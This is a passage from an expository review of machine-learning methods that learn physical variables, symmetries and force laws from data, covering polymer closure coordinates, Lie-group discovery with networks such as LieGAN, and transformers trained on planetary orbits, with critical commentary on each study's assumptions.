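Physicists already knew the order parameters of all these models. Chen, Soh and colleagues (2023), in *Constructing Custom Thermodynamics Using Deep Learning*, looked for macrovariables of a polymer that a flow pulls straight. Their simulated chain had 300 beads, giving 900 coordinates. They supplied one macrovariable, the chain's extension along the flow, Z₁. Extension alone is not enough to predict how a chain unfolds, because chains that start with similar extensions can take very different times. The program had to add *closure coordinates*, which complete a set of variables whose future values can be predicted from their current ones. Shalizi and Moore's observer completes a macrostate in a similar way.

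The program learned the coordinates together with a law of motion,

dZ/dt = −(A + W)∇V + noise,

where the matrix A describes dissipation, W describes forces that conserve V, and V is a potential that Chen and colleagues interpret as a generalized free energy. Networks represented all these functions, but the form of the law came from Onsager's principle, a standard description of systems that relax towards equilibrium. Chen and colleagues proved that if the full system obeys a law of this form, a good reduced description approximately does too. The form is therefore a reasonable assumption for the polymer, but the program did not discover it.

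After training on 610 trajectories, the model with two closure coordinates accurately predicted the distribution of unfolding times for three new starting shapes. Chen and colleagues chose the number of closure coordinates by trial and error. To interpret the two coordinates, they calculated which small changes in the chain's shape altered each one most. One tracked the distance between the chain's ends along the flow, and the other tracked how folded the chain was, which depends on whether both ends lie on the same side of its center.

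The learned potential had two minima, corresponding to a fully stretched chain and its mirror image, and two saddle points, corresponding to folded chains. Chains that unfolded slowly spent a long time near a saddle point. Chen and colleagues used this to speed up unfolding in the simulation. They switched off the flow while a chain was folded, waited until random motion had moved it in a favorable direction, and switched the flow on again.

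They also report an "effective equation of state" near the stretched shape:

δV ≈ 153.1 (δZ₁ − 1.54 δZ₂)² + 205.5 δZ₂² + 36.96 δZ₃²,

where δ denotes a small deviation from the minimum. The name promises too much. Almost any smooth function looks quadratic near a minimum, so only the coefficients came from the data. An equation of state for a gas relates pressure to temperature and volume. The polymer experiments used a single flow strength and did not treat temperature as a variable, so the formula cannot show how the chain's behavior depends on either.

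The motion doesn't fully determine V either. For example, the law dx/dt = −x follows from V = x²/2 with A = 1, but also from V = x²/2 + x⁴/4 with A = 1/(1 + x²). Both potentials have their minimum at x = 0 but rise at different rates. In equilibrium physics, a relation between dissipation and noise would remove this ambiguity, but the program learned the noise separately. The locations of the minima and saddle points are therefore more reliable than the learned energies between them.

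Chen and colleagues then stretched real DNA molecules in an electric field. Two molecules that looked alike at the start had slightly different values of Z₂, and the learned potential correctly indicated that they would stretch differently. The researchers calculated these coordinates from the positions of each molecule's ends and center, so the comparison tested their interpretation of the coordinates more than the network that had learned them. They analyzed only a few selected molecules, so the comparison can't establish a success rate.

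In a second application, they supplied the average numbers of infected and susceptible people in a simulated epidemic. The program added one coordinate, which tracked how much the two groups overlapped in space. An epidemiologist might well have chosen the same variable, because infection requires contact.

### Relational macrostates

Zhang and Walker (2022), in *A Relational Macrostate Theory Guides Artificial Intelligence to Learn Macro*, do not start from a chosen macrovariable. They start from pairs of related observations u and v, such as a system's state at two times, or the parameters of a system and the pattern it produces. Two values of u belong to the same macrostate if they imply the same probabilities for the macrostate of v, and the same holds in the other direction. Their program, MacroNet, trains one network φ on u and another, ψ, on v to minimize the average of

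|φ(u) − ψ(v)|²

plus a term that pushes the outputs towards independent normal distributions, which rules out constant outputs.

Zhang and Walker argue that Shalizi and Moore's approach excludes the energy of an oscillator. Two states with the same energy but different phases have different futures, so a definition based on predicting the full state must separate them. This is true if the observer wants to predict position and momentum, but Shalizi and Moore let the observer choose the variables of interest. An observer interested only in energy can predict its future value from its present one.

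To recover energy, Zhang and Walker paired each state of a simulated oscillator with its state after a random time between zero and one full period. They used the same network, with a single output, for both states. The output rose or fell steadily with energy. The random time explains much of this success. It makes every phase of the later state equally likely, whatever the earlier phase was, so energy is the only information that the two states share. The experimenters' sampling removes the phase information, much as chaos removes information about everything except the conserved quantities in Wentworth's example of balls in a box.

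Pairs of states separated by a fixed time would have been a weaker hint about what is conserved. For example, after a quarter of a period, an oscillator of unit mass and stiffness has moved from position x and momentum p to position p and momentum −x. The product x²p² is the same in both states, although it changes in between. A network trained only on such pairs could therefore have returned a quantity that isn't conserved.

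The training data also determined the network's energy scale, though the network did recover the ordering of states by energy. If the output follows a standard normal distribution and rises with energy, an output of 1 means an energy higher than 84% of those in the training data. The same state would get a different number if the experimenters had sampled more energetic oscillators. The network could not have recovered temperature or entropy, because the data contained only single oscillators, not collections of them in thermal equilibrium.

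MacroNet also found variables in a case with no textbook answer. Zhang and Walker paired the four parameters of a chemical reaction model with the patterns of spots and stripes it produces. The networks learned macrostates common to both, and parameters sampled from the macrostate of an example pattern produced similar-looking patterns. The two parameters that control how fast one chemical enters and the other leaves differed more between macrostates than the diffusion rate of the first chemical did, which suggests that they influence the pattern more. But Zhang and Walker judged the similarity of the patterns by eye, so the experiment doesn't show whether another learner would divide the patterns into the same macrostates.

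## Learning symmetries and their Lie groups from data

Physicists usually explain conserved quantities with symmetries. Energy is constant because the laws of motion don't change over time, and angular momentum is constant because the laws have no preferred direction. Programs that learn a system's symmetries could therefore offer another way to find its conserved quantities. Researchers have built many such programs since 2020, and several have recovered the symmetry group of special relativity from simulated particle collisions.

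### Generators, groups and coordinates

A *symmetry* is a transformation that leaves something unchanged, such as a formula, a law of motion or the distribution of a data set. A square looks the same after a quarter turn but not after a slightly smaller one, so its symmetries are *discrete*. The symmetries of a circle are *continuous* because it looks the same after any turn. The circle's turns form a *Lie group*, a smooth family of transformations in which any two combine to give another and each has an inverse.

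A *generator* describes the smallest steps in such a family. For linear transformations it is a matrix G, and one step moves the point v to v + εGv, where ε is tiny. Repeating the step builds up the *matrix exponential*,

exp(sG) = I + sG + s²G²/2 + s³G³/6 + …,

where I leaves every point in place and s measures how far the transformation has gone.

To find the linear generators that preserve x² + y², let one step change x by ε(ax + by) and y by ε(cx + dy). Then x² + y² changes by

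2ε [ax² + (b + c)xy + dy²].

This is zero at every point only if a = d = 0 and b = −c. Up to scale, the only solution is the matrix G with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Its square is −I, so the series adds up to I cos s + G sin s, the rotation by the angle s.

For x² + 4y², the middle term becomes (b + 4c)xy, and the solution has rows (0, −2) and (½, 0). Ordinary rotation no longer preserves the expression, but the new matrix also squares to −I, so the transformation it generates still returns every point to its start at s = 2π. A quarter turn takes the point (2, 0) to (0, 1), and x² + 4y² is 4 at both. Written in terms of x and Y = 2y, the transformation is an ordinary rotation. The change of coordinates alters the matrix but not the group. Two programs given y in different units can therefore return different matrices for the same symmetry.

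When a group has several generators, the order of transformations can matter. The *bracket* [A, B] = AB − BA measures how much it matters. For rotations in three dimensions, the bracket of the generators for two perpendicular axes is, up to sign, the generator for the third. A *Lie algebra* consists of a set of generators and all their weighted sums, provided that every bracket is also such a sum. The coefficients in the sums that equal the generators' brackets are the *structure constants*. A linear change of coordinates S turns each generator G into SGS⁻¹ but does not change the structure constants, because (SAS⁻¹)(SBS⁻¹) = SABS⁻¹. The constants do change if a learner picks different weighted sums as its basic generators, so comparing two learners still takes some algebra.

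### What Noether's theorem requires

In 1918, Emmy Noether proved that certain continuous symmetries imply conserved quantities. The theorem applies if the equations of motion follow from a Lagrangian L and the transformation leaves the *action*, the total of L over time, unchanged. If one step shifts each coordinate q by εη, the conserved quantity is

Σ η (∂L/∂v),

where v is the rate of change of q. A planet's Lagrangian is ½m(vₓ² + v_y²) − V(r), and V depends only on the distance r from the Sun. Rotation shifts x by −εy and y by εx, so the formula gives m(xv_y − yvₓ), the angular momentum.

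Noether's theorem gives no conserved quantity for a mirror reflection, because a reflection can't be done in small steps. A transformation can also turn solutions into solutions without yielding a conserved quantity. Stretching all distances fourfold and all times eightfold turns one possible planetary orbit into another, as Kepler's third law requires, but it doubles the action, so the theorem doesn't apply. A puck slowed by a friction force bv obeys the same equation everywhere on the table, yet its momentum mv decays. Its equation follows from the Lagrangian e^(bt/m)½mv², for which the theorem gives the conserved quantity e^(bt/m)mv instead. A program therefore needs a Lagrangian as well as a learned symmetry to derive a conserved quantity this way. Alet and colleagues' Noether Networks avoid this step by searching for conserved quantities directly.

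### Solving for generators

Forestano, Matchev and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Symmetries and Their Lie Groups, Algebras, and Subalgebras*, automated the search for generators. Their program can evaluate a function φ at any point but doesn't use its formula. It looks for a G that minimizes

average of [φ(v + εGv) − φ(v)]² / ε².

G = 0 would be a perfect but useless answer, so a second term pushes the sum of the squared entries of G towards 2. For several generators, a third term penalizes overlap between them, and a fourth penalizes any part of a bracket that is not a weighted sum of the generators.

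The researchers choose the number of generators and check whether the loss falls to zero. When the preserved quantity was the length of a vector in the plane, training succeeded with one generator but not with two. In three dimensions, it succeeded with one or three generators but not with two or four. Two fail because combining rotations about two axes produces rotations about the third. In four dimensions, the program found closed algebras with up to four generators and with six, but not with five or seven. The researchers hadn't expected the algebra with four, although group theory accounts for it. They went as far as the 45 generators of rotation in ten dimensions. *Accelerated Discovery of Machine-Learned Symmetries* (2023) extended the approach to the exceptional Lie groups G2, F4 and E6.

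They also applied the program to the spacetime interval of special relativity, here written t² − x² − y² − z². The transformations that preserve it form the *Lorentz group*. It has three generators for rotations and three for *boosts*, which change the observer's velocity. The program recovered all six, along with many smaller algebras inside the full one.

In the Lorentz example, Forestano and colleagues supplied noise-free values of t² − x² − y² − z² at points drawn from a normal distribution, although they describe their method as working "without any prior assumptions or prejudice". Any quadratic expression that involves all n variables independently has exactly n(n − 1)/2 linear generators, so choosing four variables fixed the count at six. The plus and minus signs determined which generators were boosts. The experiment is a good test of the search, but it doesn't test whether nature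 has the symmetry. With measured data, another network would first have to learn φ.

One of their smaller examples shows that different groups can have the same structure constants. For the product xy, the program found the matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which shrinks x and stretches y. A single generator always has a zero bracket with itself, so this squeeze has the same Lie algebra as rotation in the plane. But the groups are different, because continued rotation eventually returns to the start and continued squeezing doesn't.

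### Learning which changes to ignore

Image classifiers often train on altered copies of each picture, such as rotated ones, so that they learn to ignore the alteration. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced Augerino, which learns how large the alterations should be. It transforms each input x with

g = exp(Σ εᵢθᵢGᵢ),

where each εᵢ is a random number between −1 and 1, and minimizes

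average of ℓ(f(gx)) − λ Σ θᵢ².

Here f is the classifier, ℓ its error and θᵢ the learned range for generator Gᵢ. The second term rewards wide ranges. The error alone wouldn't, because wider alterations help with new data but don't lower the training loss, as *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) points out. The reward widens each range until the altered pictures become hard to classify.

Benton and colleagues found that the regularizer's weight λ made little difference. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) reproduces one of their results but calls the regularizer crucial. The two findings are compatible, since some regularization may be necessary but a small amount may be enough. The form of the regularizer can also matter. The later paper's network missed the correct angle when combined with Augerino's reward.

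The designers supplied all six generators (two translations, a rotation, two scalings and a shear), so the program only had to learn the range of each. It learned invariance to all rotations for randomly rotated handwritten digits, with 98.9% test accuracy, and no invariance for faces when the task was to report the angle of rotation. The digit data have a symmetry that the digits' meanings lack, because an upside-down 6 kept its label even though a reader would call it a 9.

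In a third test, each picture showed one of two video game characters, either upright or upside down, then tilted by up to 45°. The labels identified the character and which way up it was. Augerino correctly learned to rotate pictures by up to 45°, the point at which rotated upright and upside-down characters begin to overlap. If the tilt had been at most 10°, the overlap would have begun only at 80°, and Augerino could have learned a much wider range under the same labeling rule.

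*Automatic Symmetry Discovery with Lie Algebra Convolutional Network* (Dehmamy, Walters and colleagues, 2021) introduced L-conv, a layer whose generators are learned together with the network's other weights. An ordinary convolutional layer applies the same weights to shifted copies of a picture. A continuous group has infinitely many transformations, so L-conv uses only the input and a small step along each generator. *Neural Discovery of Permutation Subgroups* (2023) describes L-conv as an infinitesimal version of convolution over a group.

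Large transformations then require many layers. For example, building a quarter turn from ten steps of the form v + εGv lengthens every vector by 13%, and a hundred steps still lengthen it by 1.2%. Yang, Walters and colleagues (2023) therefore warn in *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery* that the method may require too much computation to be practical.

### Fooling a discriminator

Desai, Nachman and Thaler (2021), in *SymmetryGAN*, looked for transformations of a whole data set. One function, g, transforms the data points, while a second network, the discriminator d, estimates the probability that a point is an original. The loss is

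−average of [log d(x) + log(1 − d(g(x)))].

Training adjusts the discriminator to lower the loss and g to raise it. If the transformed data have the same distribution as the originals, the discriminator's best output is ½ for every input, and the loss reaches its maximum of 2 log 2, or about 1.39.

Preserving the data's distribution is too weak a requirement for a symmetry. Suppose waiting times x follow an exponential distribution, with many short waits and few long ones. The map x → −log(1 − e^(−x)) exchanges long and short waits and leaves the distribution unchanged, but it would not ordinarily be considered a symmetry. Desai and colleagues show that every continuous distribution of a single variable has such a map, so they also require g to preserve a reference distribution, which they compare to an inertial frame in mechanics. They chose a uniform reference, which allows only maps that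 preserve area or volume, and searched only the linear ones. The symmetries of the data therefore depend partly on the choice of reference.

Their test on a two-dimensional bell curve with variances 1 and 2 resembles the example of x² + 4y². When the program searched only ordinary rotations and changes of size, it found no rotation except the half turn. When it searched all linear maps, it also found rotations by other angles, in a stretched form. The researchers call the resulting group difficult to describe in closed form, but in the coordinates x and y/√2 it is the group of rotations and reflections of a circle.

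A search that is too narrow can also produce a false symmetry. A bell curve centered on 0.5 has the mirror symmetry x → 1 − x. When the researchers allowed only maps of the form 1 + cx, runs that started with a positive c converged to 1 + 0.5x, which is not a symmetry. Researchers can detect such failures from the loss, which reaches 2 log 2 only for a true symmetry.

SymmetryGAN learns one transformation at a time. Yang and colleagues' LieGAN uses the adversarial method to learn generators, which are matrices L₁, L₂, …. It transforms each input and its correct output together by exp(Σ wᵢLᵢ), with random weights wᵢ. One extra penalty discourages transformations that leave the data unchanged, and another discourages duplicate generators.

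On simulated pairs of bodies that orbit each other, LieGAN's generator had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the true rotation, where 1 means identical up to scale. A version of Augerino that had to learn its own generator reached only 0.488. SymmetryGAN learned only a single quarter turn, though its matrix looked right because a quarter turn has the same matrix as the generator. A network with LieGAN's learned symmetry built in had a test error of 0.000064, compared with 0.0000095 for one with the exact symmetry and 0.085 for an ordinary network.

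However, the bodies moved in nearly circular orbits, where letting time pass has almost the same effect as rotating the whole system. These orbits therefore hardly distinguish the two symmetries, which Noether's theorem links to energy and angular momentum respectively.

The data also left the matrix partly undetermined. Yang and colleagues had restricted LieGAN to transforming each position and momentum separately. When they let it mix the two bodies' coordinates, it returned a different matrix that worked on the same data. The bodies had equal masses and the origin lay halfway between them, so each body's position was always the negative of the other's. A program can then replace part of one position with the negative of the other without changing any result.

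A similar ambiguity probably affected SymmetryGAN's test on simulated events from the Large Hadron Collider. Each event produced two narrow sprays of particles, called jets, and the program received the two components of each jet's momentum perpendicular to the beam. When it could rotate each jet by its own angle, it correctly learned to rotate both by the same angle. When it could use any rotation of the four components, it found transformations that kept the jets' directions almost evenly spread. The departure from an even spread was 0.0058 for one jet and 0.0090 for the other, compared with 0.37 and 0.34 for random rotations and 0.0010 for sampling noise. But Desai and colleagues could not determine which group these transformations belonged to. The jets fly apart in opposite directions, so their momenta nearly cancel, and the data provide little information about how a symmetry should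 transform the small remainder.

### The Lorentz group from collision data

The best-known test uses the Top Quark Tagging Reference Dataset, which contains two million simulated jets. For each jet, it lists the energy E and momentum (pₓ, p_y, p_z) of up to 200 particles. The task is to tell whether the jet came from a top quark or a lighter one. The answer doesn't depend on the observer's orientation or velocity, so the correct rule has Lorentz symmetry.

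Several later papers used the same data. Two are from the research group behind LieGAN: *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (2023), which trains an encoder while learning linear symmetries of its latent variables, and *AtlasD* (2025), which presents a method designed for local symmetries that also looks for discrete ones. *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (2025), from a different group, introduces LieNLSD, which builds generators from a library of functions.

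| Method | Supplied by the researchers | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| LieGAN | linear maps, seven generators | three rotations, three boosts, one scaling |
| *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* | four latent variables, six generators | unfamiliar matrices with structure constants similar to the Lorentz group's |
| *AtlasD* | 64 starting matrices for the discrete search | rotations, boosts and a mirror reflection |
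| LieNLSD | a library of the four components E, pₓ, p_y, p_z | three rotations, three boosts, one scaling |

To measure how close LieGAN came, Yang and colleagues calculated which quadratic expression its generators preserve. If a matrix J holds the coefficients of the expression, each generator L must satisfy

LᵀJ + JL = 0.

For the Lorentz group, J has 1, −1, −1, −1 on its diagonal. The calculated J had a cosine similarity of −0.9975 with this matrix. The minus sign doesn't matter because J and −J satisfy the same equation.

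A classifier with the learned J built in reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for one with the exact symmetry and 93.4% for the same kind of network without the symmetry. Because the symmetry made so little difference to accuracy, the classifier's success is weak evidence for the learned J.

The number of generators is a more serious concern. *Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types* (2024) reran LieGAN with seven and with nine generators and reports that the wrong number makes LieGAN's results worse. Its figures only partly support this. With nine generators instead of seven, the overlap between generators rose from 0.58 to 1.13, but the average error in the space they span fell slightly, from 2.49 to 2.22. With seven, that error ranged from 1.28 to 4.07, so LieGAN's results varied widely even with a suitable number. The paper's own method, LieSD, ranks candidate generators by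 a score that indicates which are valid, and LieNLSD also determines their number automatically.

*Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* converted the four numbers into 128. The recovered matrices did not match LieGAN's, but their structure constants resembled the Lorentz group's, as they should if the group is unchanged by a change of coordinates. The 128 numbers were a weighted sum of four fixed patterns, so the Lorentz transformations were still linear in the new variables, although the paper presents this as a test of nonlinear symmetries.

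### Symmetries of the data and symmetries of the law

A law can have a symmetry that the data lack. Gravity has no preferred direction, but the planets all orbit in nearly the same plane, so rotating their positions out of that plane changes the distribution of the data. An adversarial program can recover a symmetry exactly only if the data are spread along the paths that the symmetry traces out, which for rotations means evenly over all angles. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real data often don't meet this condition, but they prove that, under further assumptions, a partly correct set of generators still has a lower loss than an entirely wrong one.

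No data set can have a distribution that boosts leave unchanged. A boost along a photon's path multiplies its energy by a constant factor. If a boost that doubles the energy left the distribution unchanged, there would have to be as many photons with energies between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on without end. LieGAN can therefore match boosted data to the originals only approximately, and only for small boosts. This makes its approximate recovery of the boosts impressive, but accepting approximate matches could also let it accept transformations that are not symmetries of the law.

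Scaling appears to be one of these. The top quark has a definite mass, and doubling all the momenta in a jet would double the jet's mass, so the jet would no longer look as if it came from a top quark. LieGAN may have found scaling because most particles in such jets move at almost the speed of light, which makes E² nearly equal to pₓ² + p_y² + p_z². The Lorentz transformations and scaling are the only continuous linear transformations that preserve this relation, and their seven generators are the ones LieGAN returned. A program could have found all seven from the energies and momenta of single particles without learning anything about top quarks. Finding them this way would still be evidence that the relation between energy and momentum has Lorentz symmetry, but not that the rule separating the two kinds of jet does.

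*AtlasD* had no examples from which to learn time reversal, a symmetry in the full Lorentz group. Time reversal would turn positive energies into negative ones, and every energy in the data is positive.

Methods that test a function φ directly, such as that of Forestano and colleagues, don't need evenly spread data, because they test whether φ stays the same when its input changes slightly. But if φ is a trained network, it is reliable only near its training data, so these methods can't establish that a symmetry holds in unsampled situations.

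The collisions also came from a simulator with special relativity built in, so the experiment itself shows only that a program can recover a symmetry already in the simulator.

### Symmetries hidden by coordinates

LieGAN can find only linear symmetries of its inputs. Liu and Tegmark (2021), in *Machine-learning hidden symmetries*, let a network change the coordinates until a symmetry becomes visible. An oscillator with position x and momentum p obeys dx/dt = p and dp/dt = −x in suitable units, and these equations keep their form under rotation in the plane of x and p. The researchers disguised this by switching to a = e^(x/2) − 1 and b = e^(p/2) − 1, which gives

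da/dt = (1 + a) ln(1 + b),  db/dt = −(1 + b) ln(1 + a).

Their network maps the original coordinates z to new coordinates z′, and the program rewrites the equations in terms of z′. It then applies an operator that returns zero if the equations have the desired symmetry. For translation, this operator takes the derivative in the direction of the shift. The loss is the average squared result, divided by a factor that keeps the network from lowering the loss by rescaling the coordinates.

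Liu and Tegmark's program recovered the hidden symmetries in all six systems they tested, three of which they had disguised themselves. For small swings of a double pendulum, it found the two independent patterns of motion, which are not apparent from the angles of the arms. For a particle moving at constant velocity, infinitely many coordinate changes worked equally well, so finding the symmetry did not determine a unique set of variables.

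The most famous example is a black hole that doesn't rotate. In the coordinates that Karl Schwarzschild introduced, space at a fixed time is curved. At a distance r = 8M from the center, where M is the mass in suitable units, one unit of r corresponds to a length of 1.15. Seventeen years passed before physicists understood that another time coordinate makes space at a fixed time flat. The network learned this change,

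t′ = t + 2M [2u + ln((u − 1)/(u + 1))], with u = √(r/2M).

The hidden translation symmetry is that flat space looks the same after a shift in any direction. But only space at a fixed time has this symmetry. Clocks still run at a rate that depends on their distance from the black hole, so a shift changes how objects fall, and Noether's theorem gives no conserved momentum.

Liu and Tegmark supplied the formula for the black hole's geometry, the rule for rewriting it in new coordinates and the symmetry to look for, so the network only had to find the coordinate change. That is still a hard problem, and in relativity a solution is informative because curvature rules out most candidate symmetries. Finding a hidden symmetry in equations of motion can be much less informative, because some hidden translation symmetry always exists locally around any state that is not at rest. Suitable coordinates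 make every nearby state drift at the same constant velocity.

LieNLSD avoids a learned coordinate change by allowing nonlinear terms in the generators. This makes the results easier to read, but LieNLSD can find only symmetries that its library of terms can express. In the coordinates a and b, the oscillator's rotation has the components (1 + a) ln(1 + b) and −(1 + b) ln(1 + a), so a library of polynomials could only approximate it. On the collision data, the library contained only the four momentum components, so LieNLSD could find only linear symmetries.

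A language model can derive symmetries from an equation instead of from data. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the physicist Alex Lupsasca documents how GPT-5 Pro derived symmetries of the equation for certain waves around a rotating black hole. One of them is a scaling symmetry that helps explain why, in general relativity, a steady tidal force doesn't deform black holes. Since the model used no data, uneven sampling could not distort the result. But Lupsasca describes the result as a (re)derivation, and a model trained on physicists' writing is not an independent learner.

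## Planetary orbits and the different descriptions learned from them

Physicists describe a planet's motion around a star in two ways. Johannes Kepler described the whole path, an ellipse with the Sun at one of its two focal points. Isaac Newton described the force on the planet at each moment, which pulls it toward the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance. The ellipse follows from this force. For a single planet, both descriptions give the same predictions, so a network that predicts orbits well could have learned either one, or neither. Which it learns depends on how researchers build and test it.

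### A force law from solar system data

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the motions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The data ran from 1980 to 2013 in 30-minute steps, and they kept the last three years for validation.

For each pair of bodies, the network receives the displacement between them and one adjustable number per body, and it outputs a vector. It assigns this vector to one body and the opposite vector to the other. It then sums the vectors on each body and divides by that body's number to predict its acceleration. In mechanics, the vector is a force and the number is a mass. The equal and opposite vectors follow Newton's third law, and the division follows his second law, F = ma.

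After training, the predicted accelerations had an error of about 0.2%, and the numbers matched the true masses with an average error of 9.1%. Lemos and colleagues then used the symbolic regression library PySR to find a formula for the force part of the network. Among more than a hundred million candidates, the one with the best balance of accuracy and length was

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the displacement, r its length and G a constant. This is Newton's law of gravitation. When the researchers put the formula in place of the network and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted after several months.

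The remaining errors in the masses were largest for bodies that have little effect on others. A body's mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on its neighbors. The masses of Mercury and Venus are hard to estimate because neither planet has moons.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their result depended on built-in assumptions. Besides the two laws of motion, they assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies, add up, and depend only on displacement and one number per body. They rotated the data at random so that no direction was special, and they gave the network the logarithm of the distance. The formula search received the distance as an extra input, used only the four arithmetic operations and favored short formulas. The method still had to learn the inverse-square relationship, the role of the masses and their values from the data.

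The third law also explains why the network found mass itself rather than some other function of it. Suppose the network had stored the square of each mass. Two bodies with masses 1 and 2, a unit distance apart, with G = 1, have accelerations of 2 and 1. Multiplying these by the stored numbers, 1 and 4, gives forces of 2 and 4, which violates the third law. The same argument excludes every function of mass except a constant multiple, and the designers fixed the multiple by setting the Sun's number to 1.

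The data also depended on a theory of gravity, although the researchers describe them as real observations. The data came from HORIZONS, a NASA service that calculates positions by integrating equations of motion fitted to astronomical measurements. Astronomers had not observed each moon every half hour, so the missing positions were calculated from those equations.

A program with different built-in laws can describe the same motion without forces. In *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019), the program assumes a principle of least action and learns a function of two successive positions, a discrete version of a Lagrangian. After training on simulated orbits of Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Ceres and Jupiter, it could predict the orbit of a device launched from Earth's orbit at a higher speed. According to the paper, it did so without learning Newton's laws.

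### Accurate orbits without a force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, without building in any mechanics. It had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, like a word in a text. The network had to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Its R² was above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the previous position.

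Vafa and colleagues developed the *inductive-bias probe* to test whether the network had learned Newton's description. The probe examines how a network generalizes from a few examples of a new task. A hypothesis about the world specifies which situations count as the same state, so a network that has learned the hypothesis should give similar answers in similar states, whatever the new task is.

For the orbits, the hypothetical state consisted of the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses. The researchers generated 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples whose labels were a weighted sum of these state variables. They then *fine-tuned* a separate copy of the network on each data set, which means that they continued its training on the new task. For two inputs x and x′, they calculated

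I(x, x′) = −average over data sets D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²,

where m_D(x) is the answer of the copy fine-tuned on D. They compared this score with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The two scores should agree if the network generalizes as Newton's description suggests. They agreed poorly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

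For tasks with a finite number of states, the probe depends only on which inputs share a state, so renaming or reparametrizing the states makes no difference. The orbit version loses some of this advantage because its labels are weighted sums of particular variables. A network that organized orbits by the shape of their ellipses could score badly on this version.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force. It did poorly on orbits from our solar system after receiving 1% of the correct forces. They then trained it on force magnitudes from about 10,000 simulated systems and used PySR to find a formula for its answers. They repeated the search on five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. Two of them were

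F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁),

where m₁ is one of the two masses. For the oracle, the search returned Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The failure is real, but this explanation is doubtful, because the five samples were random draws from the same test set and all the answers came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. More likely, no short formula fitted the network's answers, and the search returned a different bad fit each time. The first formula above is hardly a law. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, it is at most 0.001 in these data, so the formula is constant to within a few parts in a million.

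The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its orbit around a much heavier star barely depends on that mass, so the mass can't be inferred from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labeled points from every test orbit in the training data. They also ran a fairer version in which two bodies of comparable mass circle their common center. In that case, the masses can be calculated from the positions, since the distances from the center give their ratio and the period gives their sum. The network still failed, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

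Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. This suggests that such networks instead learn a macrovariable suited to their training goal, which in this case was to predict moves.

### Tokens, noise and the length of memory

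In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that three design choices explain the transformer's failure on orbits. One is the use of tokens that each stand for a bin of coordinate values. Each bin starts with a random vector, so neighboring bins are initially as unrelated as distant ones. In the network of Vafa and colleagues, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map of space can't calculate distances, and therefore forces.

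In small experiments with sine waves, they found that the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality. This is convincing evidence that fine bins make the map hard to learn. It is weaker evidence that the poor map caused the failure with forces, because each token still identifies its bin exactly and the network predicted orbits very accurately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network could have stored the map in a nonlinear form.

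Continuous coordinates avoid this problem, but the network uses its own predictions as inputs for later ones, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens for every amount of data tested. Without noise, they could do worse than tokens when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that tokens worked better.

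These two changes improved the predictions, but an accurate representation of force also required a shorter *context length*, the number of past positions the network can use. Liu and colleagues tried a context length of 2 because predicting a planet's motion with Newton's law requires only its position and velocity, which can be estimated from two successive positions. They trained linear probes for the force and for the shape and orientation of the ellipse.

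| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

The ellipse parameters were half the long axis (a), half the short axis (b), and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the star towards the planet's closest approach. Liu and colleagues call the network with the short context Newtonian and the one with the long context Keplerian. In their view, the Keplerian network only fits curves, whereas scientific understanding requires the mechanism that produces them.

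### One orbit in numbers

The distinction looks different in a worked example. Liu and colleagues simulated every orbit with GM = 1, where M is the star's mass. Take an orbit with a = 1 and an eccentricity e of 0.6, which means that the star lies 0.6 from the center of the ellipse. Then b = √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. For a planet of unit mass:

| Point on the orbit | Distance r | Speed v | Energy ½v² − 1/r | Angular momentum | Force 1/r² |
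|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the star | 0.4 | 2 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 6.25 |
| End of the short axis | 1 | 1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 1 |
| Farthest from the star | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.125 − 0.625 = −0.5 | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.39 |

The force changes by a factor of 16, but the energy E and the angular momentum L stay the same. They also determine the size and shape of the ellipse:

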